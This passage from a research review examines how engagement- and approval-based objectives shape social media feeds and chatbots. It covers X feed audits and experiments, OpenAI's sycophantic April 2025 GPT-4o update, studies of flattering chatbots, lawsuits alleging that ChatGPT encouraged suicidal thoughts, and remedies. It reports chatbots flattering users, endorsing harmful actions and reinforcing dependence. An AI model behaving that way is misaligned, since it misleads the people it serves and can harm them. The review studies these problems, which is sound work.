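Twenty of the participants then built a feed for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, from a set of 15 posts. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random orderings did. They had more trustworthy sources near the top and leaned left, as the participants did overall, while the engagement ranking leaned right. But they mixed political viewpoints about as much as that ranking did. People may be more open to opposing views when choosing for an imaginary stranger than for themselves, which could explain why the participants kept this mix, whereas Milli and colleagues' re-ranking removed opponents' posts.

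The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded anyone who didn't have one. Before that exclusion, 34 of 38 eligible people had a gap, but the test was easy to meet. People only had to respond to low-quality news in the first feed and then give that kind of post no more than one coin.

### Posts that go against a user's values

Asking about individual posts is slow, so Epstein and colleagues asked people about their values instead. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants rated how important they found each of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security, taken from a standard psychological scale. The researchers trained a language model on human judgements and used it to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts each participant followed. They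 then estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed.

They compared the orderings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Compared with the user's own values | All users | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | about the same | about the same |
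| Values the algorithm promotes | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People mostly follow accounts that share their values, but X's algorithm tends to promote the posts from those accounts that match their values less closely. The average correlation between users' values and what the algorithm promotes is weak, and for Republicans it is close to zero. In a replication, it was slightly positive for Republicans (0.04) and again negative for Democrats (−0.20). The evidence for a party difference is therefore stronger than the evidence that X's feed works against everyone's values. Users didn't seem to notice much of this, since both groups believed on average that the algorithm promoted values somewhat in line with their own.

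Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). If people reply to argue and the ranking weights replies heavily, the feed will show them more posts to argue with. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* makes the broader claim that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Epstein and colleagues' paper doesn't support that claim, because replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement.

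The evidence about replies is also thin. The researchers had value labels for 961 engagements from 149 people, so at that rate only about 65 were replies. They say the mechanism still needs to be tested causally. A simpler explanation may account for part of the result. X tended to promote posts that expressed rule-following, security and tradition, and to demote posts that expressed caring and dependability. Anyone who values caring more than tradition would find such a feed misaligned, regardless of which posts they reply to.

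Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave some support to the explanation based on replies. Responding to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said that predicted replies had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger). Bier also said that X had since multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data, but if these claims are right, the 2024 results may no longer describe X's feed.

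*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) also found a gap between values and engagement, though a smaller one. When users re-ranked their feeds by values they had chosen, the new order did not correlate with the engagement order.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on how X's feed affects people. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. They worked without X's cooperation. The final sample had 4,965 people, about three-quarters of whom had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

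This gave them two experiments, one measuring the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had used the chronological feed, and the other the effect of switching it off for the rest. The results are again in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that the investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
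| Pro-Kremlin views of the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Affective polarisation is the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Of the effects in the table, only the first four in the "switched on" column are statistically significant, and they are small but noticeable. For example, people who switched to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president. The changes seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

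Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. A lack of participants can't explain this, because about 3,760 people took part in that comparison, three times as many as in the other.

The researchers found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20 per cent more conservative posts and 3 per cent more liberal ones. It also showed 27 per cent more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. At the end of the study, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off didn't unfollow the accounts they had found through it, so they kept seeing much of the same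 material.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments on feeds had suggested otherwise. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Meta, which owns both platforms, could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and had no say over the conclusions.

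People given the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, although Facebook users saw less uncivil language. Yet Guess and colleagues detected no significant change in political knowledge, polarisation or other key attitudes. In a companion experiment, removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds didn't change political attitudes either, but people knew less about the news as a result.

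In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) identified a problem with Guess and colleagues' comparison of Facebook's algorithmic and chronological feeds. Guess and colleagues had not reported that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment, many of them to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that was stricter than usual. It found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 per cent over a period that overlapped with the experiment. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, but if they were, Facebook's usual algorithm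 would have shown only about 22 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Guess and colleagues switched the algorithm off for people who were already using it and found no change in opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found the same when they switched it off. The two experiments disagree only if removing an algorithm undoes its earlier effects, and the accounts people had come to follow on X are a reason to doubt that it does. We can only infer that the same thing happened on Facebook, because no experiment there switched the algorithm on for people who weren't already using it.

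Both experiments also found no change in affective polarisation. The opinions that changed on X were about events in that summer's news, on which people may have had less settled views. The platforms also differed, as X in 2023 had a new owner and promoted conservative posts, while Facebook in late 2020 was trying to contain a crisis. An algorithm that favoured both sides equally might push users in opposite directions without changing the average opinion.

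Differences between the users who chose each feed are harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. X users had to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who did were older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and got similar results. But people who like to control what they see might also react differently when they lose that control, and no survey question measured this preference.

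Turning a feed's ranking algorithm on or off may also be too blunt a test, because it changes many things at once. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that moving only the hostile partisan posts within people's X feeds did change how they felt about the other party.

### Missing what users want, harming them and harming society

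The evidence differs for three claims that critics of feeds often conflate: that feeds don't match what users say they want, that feeds harm users, and that feeds harm society.

The audits support the first claim for political posts on Twitter and, less firmly, for the values of Democrats on X. Even there, "what users want" can mean what they actually want to read or what they ideally want to read, and a feed that serves one preference could fail to serve the other as a result. In an experiment described in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, people were more likely to click on articles that matched their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. When the recommendations matched their ideal preferences, they felt that their time was better spent and were willing to pay more for the service.

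So far, these experiments haven't shown that feed algorithms harm users' lives. Gauthier and colleagues found that seven weeks of X's algorithm worsened wellbeing by 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Their figures are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a decline of about 0.1. Milli and colleagues measured anger in response to single posts, but didn't follow people to see whether it lasted. The chronological feed isn't clearly better for users either. A commentator in Tech Policy Press points out that people in the Meta experiment liked the posts in that feed less.

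The experiment on X shows that the feed influenced people's opinions, but whether this harmed society depends on what one thinks of the opinions they moved towards. A critic could reasonably object that nobody should have such influence over voters without their knowledge, whichever way their opinions move. That objection is about power and consent, so the size of the effect can't settle it.

The most serious claim about ranking's effect on society is that it changes what politicians and publishers produce, as political parties told Facebook's researchers in 2019. These field experiments could not have detected that, because they changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else kept posting for the usual algorithm. The treatment and control groups therefore drew on the same supply of posts. To test the claim, a company would have to change the ranking for whole countries at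 a time and compare what their parties and newspapers then posted.

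## Chatbots trained on approval: experiments on users and reports of harm

Because a chatbot writes its own text instead of ranking other people's posts, as a feed does, training can fit its answers much more closely to whatever earns approval. This can lead to sycophancy, which means flattering users or siding with them too readily. The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT.

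### How an update made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT with several rewards. Some reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The weight of each reward affects how the chatbot behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory, which lets the chatbot draw on a user's earlier conversations. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

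An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the chatbot can give a frank answer or a flattering one.

| | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total if thumbs have 20% of the weight | Total if thumbs have 40% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher once thumbs ratings have more than a third of the weight. The same would happen if two separate changes each moved 20 per cent of the weight to signals that favour agreement, since together they would move 40 per cent. A developer who tested each change alone would see the frank answer score higher both times. This fits OpenAI's report that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

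Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety checks and an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their responses with everyone else's. The automated test results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response, which it later described as "the wrong call".

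The A/B test was a poor check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had just trained the model to improve.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said that, as well as flattering users, the withdrawn model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

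OpenAI published this account a week after the launch and called it an "early assessment". The account doesn't compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that reward. The explanation is plausible, though, because Williams and colleagues had already produced similar behaviour by training a chatbot on simulated users' ratings.

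In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to let users choose among several personalities. In its later account, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, would block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and would give more weight to testers' impressions. These changes address the failure to notice the problem more directly than they address the cause of the sycophancy, since long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval.

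### What agreeable answers do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether flattery from chatbots affects people's judgement. They first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did.

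That figure combines three sets of prompts. On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average was 48 per cent higher. This probably means 48 percentage points, or a rate of about 87 per cent, because the paper labels each model with its difference from the human rate. A relative increase of 48 per cent would give a rate of about 58 per cent.

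The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. The researchers count the human rate for these posts as zero because of how they chose them, but individual readers may well have sided with some of the posters.

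The third set described 6,560 potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The researchers counted only answers that explicitly took a side, and the models endorsed the action in 47 per cent of those. The median model gave 1,432 such answers, so explicit endorsements made up roughly one in ten of all its answers.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, having published their plans in advance. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how the agreeable answers changed people's views, in points on a seven-point scale.

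| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone of the answer | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the answer supposedly came from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, where willingness to repair the relationship fell by about 10 per cent. The researchers also asked participants to write to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read critical answers, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read agreeable ones. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but nobody followed up to see whether the participants reconciled with the other person.

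People still preferred the agreeable answers, rating them 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and were about 13 per cent more willing to return to it with similar questions. In the second experiment, people who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected. Participants often described the agreeable chatbots as fair or honest.

### Objections to the comparison

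The experiments' largest weakness is the lack of a neutral condition. They compared agreeable answers with disapproving ones, so the results can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took "neutral" answers as implicit approval.

A later paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng, 2026), compared agreeable with neutral answers about conflicts in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation, the agreeable chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because people can blame someone and still be willing to apologise. But part of the effect in those experiments may have come from criticism making people more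 conciliatory.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a different objection in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts that training on users' preferences predictably produces sycophancy, but questions the human baselines because the judgements of online strangers may not reflect real social interactions, in which people flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng adds that reducing sycophancy could also reduce the apparent empathy that makes chatbots appealing.

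In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single baseline is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They defend comparing the chatbot with strangers who have no stake in the dispute, since users often see AI as a neutral outside opinion. They also report similar results using judgements from paid online workers. It is still unknown whether a close friend would be more or less agreeable than a chatbot.

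### How the preference gets back into training

If people rate agreeable answers more highly, RLHF will make those answers more common. If people also return more often to an agreeable chatbot, a company that compares versions by usage will tend to keep the more agreeable one. Cheng and colleagues argue that this has probably changed how models behave. They didn't train any models, so the argument is an inference from users' preferences, but OpenAI's account of its update supports it.

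An experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues gives a rough idea of how strong the pressure towards agreeableness could be. After talking briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, 500 people chose one to continue with. The agreeable chatbot was chosen by 54.6 per cent. If the other two split the remaining choices equally, people were 2.4 times as likely to choose the agreeable chatbot as either alternative. Under the rule that reward models use, this corresponds to a lead of about 0.9 points, which would give training a clear signal to favour agreeableness.

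Who rates the answers probably matters. OpenAI's contractors in 2022 judged answers to other people's prompts, so any flattery wasn't aimed at them, while a user who presses thumbs-up is often judging an answer about their own life. This may be one reason the thumbs reward was riskier than the older method. But Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred agreeable answers even when they only imagined being in a dispute, so contractors aren't immune to flattery either.

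It is less clear that users are making a mistake. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people who picked the agreeable chatbot tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Someone who has had a bad day may want to feel understood more than they want advice, and a chatbot that makes them feel understood is giving them what they want. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) also found that people react well to one component of sycophancy, excitement, but not to another, obsequiousness. The gap between the training objective and the user's objective is easiest to establish when someone wanted an honest opinion and thinks they got one.

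### Several weeks with a chatbot

Single conversations can't show whether the effects build up, so Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. They randomly assigned people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those given a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where easy approval could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

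People with the agreeable chatbot ended up less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), even though they spent as much time with others as before. They also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. The agreeable chatbot didn't reduce their intellectual humility, and its effect on their emotional wellbeing didn't differ from that of the other two chatbots.

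These effects are small, and the researchers had listed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. The choice of topics also made an effect easier to find. However, three weeks is short compared with how long many people use a chatbot, and the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

OpenAI and MIT studied dependence more directly in a four-week trial. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the trial compared three versions of a chatbot (text, neutral voice and engaging voice), and personal conversations with other kinds. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that, across all versions, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use rose slightly. Participants also became slightly less lonely but socialised a little less. The trial had no comparison group without a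 chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain the changes in loneliness and socialising. This also weakens the result on dependence, though people are unlikely to become dependent on a chatbot without using one.

In trials of this kind, people who spent longer talking to a chatbot tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, according to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). But the researchers did not assign how long people talked, and lonely people may talk for longer. The paper also describes a study by Croes and Antheunis in which people found a chatbot less attractive, and confided in it less, over seven short conversations in three weeks, so repeated use does not always lead to dependence.

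None of these trials tested a training objective. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, made one version of GPT-4o agreeable, neutral or challenging by changing its instructions and editing its answers. Their results apply to training only to the extent that training produces similar behaviour.

### Return visits as a measure of quality

Companies can also measure whether people come back. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta predicts which versions of an AI assistant will increase engagement. An A/B test takes seven days and competes with other tests for users, so engineers can test only a few of the versions they produce. To help choose which ones to test, they wanted a signal that required less time and fewer users.

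The team trained a model to predict, from a conversation and the assistant's latest answer, whether the user would start a new session within six hours. They then ran each candidate version of the assistant on the same 4,832 conversations and averaged the model's predictions. To predict the result of an A/B test between two versions, they used a formula that combined the difference between the versions' averages with three other facts about them, such as whether one belonged to a more capable class of model.

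The researchers checked the method on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. It predicted a clear effect in 75 cases and was right in 58. In the other 17, the experiment found no clear effect, and the method never predicted the wrong direction. The six-hour prediction alone did much worse. It was right in 24 cases and predicted the wrong direction in 31, all of which compared different classes of model. A predicted return within six hours was therefore an unreliable guide even to engagement over a week, which is itself only a proxy for what users want.

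Meta's engineers use the combined score to decide which stages of a model's training to test on users and which system prompts to promote. Picking the highest-scoring of many versions is a form of optimisation, much like best-of-n sampling, even though the score isn't a reward in training. Li and colleagues write that "engagement is not user welfare" and that a system tuned for it can reward needlessly long interactions. Someone might return within six hours because the assistant was useful, or because its first answer was wrong. The researchers recommend that people review the results and that the score never determine launch decisions.

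The paper doesn't measure sycophancy. But if people are more willing to return to an agreeable chatbot, as Cheng and colleagues found, selecting for return visits could favour sycophancy without anyone intending it. This would be fairly easy to check by testing the same candidate versions for sycophancy.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son Adam's suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling his parents about them. Adam died by suicide in April 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the family sued that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a post on safeguards it hoped to improve and said its priority was to ensure that ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment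 worse".

Adam died on 11 April, two weeks before the update that OpenAI withdrew, so the update can't have contributed to his death. The lawsuit concerns GPT-4o as it was before the update.

The case is now part of a larger proceeding in San Francisco. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it among the cases to be heard together. The lawsuits all arise from GPT-4o, according to *Case Update* by the Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represent the Raines. There were about two dozen lawsuits in July 2026, and lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported on 4 August that the judge had approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side.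 The litigation is at an early stage and could last for years.

Eight American states also filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety when its products were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and assisted with violence and suicide. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent.

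Florida had sued in June. Texas sued later in October, after the eight states, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. In November, the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) announced a claim for $2.035 billion.

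In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system can be perfect. It also called for rules that cover the whole industry. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern events before then. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. The watchdog group Common Sense Media has said that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

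In a separate case about a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. A court could accept or reject that defence without deciding how training affected the chatbot. Similarly, the states could win by proving that OpenAI misled consumers, without showing that a particular reward made ChatGPT dangerous. The outcomes of these lawsuits may therefore reveal little about training objectives, although internal documents that emerge from them could reveal a great deal.

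### Tracing a harm to a training objective

Anyone trying to show that a training objective caused a particular harm must first show that it changed the chatbot's behaviour. The developer could train two versions that differ only in the reward, repeat this with several random seeds, and compare the answers. OpenAI could have done this with and without the thumbs reward, but outsiders lack the model and the data they would need.

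An investigator would then need evidence that the change affected what the chatbot told the person who was harmed. With the chat records, the investigator could give both versions the same conversation up to a critical point, collect many answers from each, and count how often a harmful one appeared. If both versions produced it equally often, the reward would not be the cause of that answer, even if the chatbot's answer caused the harm. This test can examine only one reply at a time, because a different earlier reply might have changed the rest of the conversation.

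The hardest part of showing that a chatbot harmed someone is showing that the person would have come to no harm without it. People may seek out a chatbot because they are already in distress, and readers of a case report can't tell what they would have done without the chatbot. Researchers can't ethically expose people to a serious risk in an experiment, so they measure milder outcomes such as willingness to apologise.

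Comparing groups of users could show whether an update increased harm overall, but serious harms are rare, so the groups would have to be very large. Suppose 1 user in 100,000 comes to serious harm in a given week, and an update raises this risk by 20 per cent. A company would need about 43 million users in each of two groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so OpenAI had enough people, but its A/B test involved only a small number of them. The full rollout then took about a day, which left almost nobody on the old version for comparison.

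Even a clear result would not show whether the new version caused a particular person's harm. If the risk rose by 20 per cent, about one in six of the harms among people using the new version would not have occurred under the old one, but no one could tell which from the statistics alone. The chat records might help, for example if someone wrote that they had changed their mind because of an answer.

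### Measuring sycophancy in newer models

The 49 per cent figure describes models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family, and developers have since replaced most of them. It shouldn't serve as an estimate for current chatbots, which could be better or worse. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Anthropic of how people ask its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance. It found that sycophancy occurred most often in conversations about relationships, and that users can push a chatbot towards validating them. The analysis is more informative than test prompts in one respect, because it uses real conversations, but knowing where sycophancy is most common gives little indication of how common it is overall.

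Results from different years are also hard to compare because researchers measure different things. Some count how often a model accepts a false statement, while others count how often it endorses the user's behaviour, supports the user's politics or fails to question how the user frames a problem. A model could improve on one measure and get worse on another. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* offers a common measure that both people and automated raters can apply.

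A chatbot's tone is a particularly poor guide to how readily it agrees with its users. Users complained about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 because it was obvious, and a developer could remove that style fairly easily. But the chatbot may still take its user's side in every quarrel. Cheng and colleagues gave some participants warm, human-like answers and others neutral, machine-like ones, and agreement had much the same effect on both groups' judgement.

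## Trials of remedies: better signals, limits on optimisation and user-set constraints

A developer who knows that a training objective misses something users want can give the algorithm a better signal, limit how far it optimises the signal it has, or let users rule out particular results. Obermeyer and colleagues improved a health tool's signal by changing its target from cost to illness. Feeds are harder to fix this way because they have no equivalent of medical records to show whether a post was worth reading.

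### Quality scores and survey answers

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years. Those users spent much less time on the platform than users with engagement-ranked feeds, and were less likely to keep coming back. But platforms could raise retention further by adding non-engagement signals to engagement-based ranking.

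One such signal is a quality score, which rates a post, for example as spam or clickbait, regardless of who sees it. Facebook removed some of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks and recovered only later. The experiments that decide whether a platform launches a feature typically last one or two weeks, so a company that relied on them would have missed these later changes and concluded that clickbait increased use.

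Platforms can also ask viewers about particular posts and rank partly by a model's predictions of their answers, as YouTube does. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys, but one said its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers. In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that this approach improved retention.

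Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. A model trained on the answers now modestly promotes or demotes videos. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.8 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. The better ratings are weak evidence on their own, because the company had trained the model to predict answers to the same survey. OpenAI's test of its flattering update had the same flaw.

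The timing of a survey also affects what it measures. Li and colleagues at Kuaishou survey viewers about their satisfaction only after they have watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so anyone who swipes away immediately is never asked. To stop the large volume of behavioural data from outweighing the few survey answers, the team gave the survey its own small set of parameters within the ranking model. They report that satisfaction improved in A/B tests, and Kuaishou now uses the system.

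### Whose objective a survey measures

In *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three survey questions on a large social media platform. They collected between 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each question and tested whether an answer helped a model predict if the person would return the next day.

| Information given to the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
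| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Also: how likely the person thought they were to come back for similar posts | 83.0% |
| Also: whether the video had been worth their time | 78.0% |
| Also: how well the video matched their interests | 78.2% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. When the team added predicted answers to the ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, a barely statistically significant gain. Users seem to have benefited too, since "not interested" responses fell by 2.6 per cent and reported content by 1.4 per cent.

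The question about time is arguably the closest of the three to what users want on reflection, but it didn't improve the forecast of retention. Someone who can't stop opening an app could truthfully say they are very likely to return. A company that chooses its questions by how well they predict retention may therefore get better at measuring its own objective but not what its users want. The forecast isn't decisive, though, because the interests question didn't improve it either, and Meta still reports that adding that question to the Reels ranking improved retention.

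### Letting users describe what they want

Instagram now shows people a list of interests that its model has inferred, and lets them delete entries or add their own. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta's engineers, reports that 393 users rated about 88.5 per cent of the listed interests as accurate. The most common reason for rejecting an entry (41 per cent of rejections) was that the user had viewed such content without being personally interested in it, and a ranking trained only on behaviour would keep treating those views as interest.

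In a randomised test, the parts of the system that act on interests users add raised the share of new interests that got a matching video the same day by 33.5 percentage points. Users liked 11.55 per cent of the videos that matched an interest they had stated and 9.90 per cent of other recommendations, but they spent 10 per cent less time on the matching ones. A feed that maximised watch time would therefore tend to show fewer of them. The comparison between matching and other videos wasn't randomised, and the system may choose worse videos for an interest it has only just learned about.

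*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a more ambitious control, with a slider for each of 19 basic values. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1:

score of a post = w(caring) × caring + w(wealth) × wealth + ...

Suppose someone sets caring to 1, wealth to −0.5 and everything else to 0. A post about volunteering that rates 5 for caring scores 5, while a post showing off a car that rates 6 for wealth scores −3.

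Researchers re-ranked people's own X feeds and asked them to pick out the re-ranked version from an unlabelled pair. When the ranking was based on one value that mattered to the person, 141 participants chose correctly 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people adjusted the ranking with sliders. Those who moved one slider chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, and those who moved more than one did so 62 per cent of the time.

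Among 47 people who could use all the sliders, the order based on their chosen values had an average rank correlation of 0.06 with X's engagement-based order. A random shuffle would average about zero, so X's order within these feeds appears unrelated to the chosen values rather than opposed to them. X had already selected all the posts, and may have left out others that people would have valued. The experiments tested whether people could recognise their feeds, not whether they were happier with them.

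In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed on Bluesky, a network that allows custom feeds. A language model then interviewed some of them about cases they might have overlooked, such as how much sarcasm they wanted in a humorous feed. Of those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the resulting feed to the one built from their first description, 29 per cent preferred the first and 23 per cent were neutral. People who revised their descriptions without an interview were split almost evenly. A custom feed may therefore be poor because people find it hard to describe what they want.

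### Effort, echo chambers and the cost to platforms

According to Cunningham and colleagues, at most a few per cent of users on most platforms use such controls. For one Meta setting, which hides the number of likes a post has received, the company's choice of default mattered far more than the existence of the control. An internal document they cite reports that 0.72 per cent of people turned the setting on themselves, but 35 per cent left it on when it was the default.

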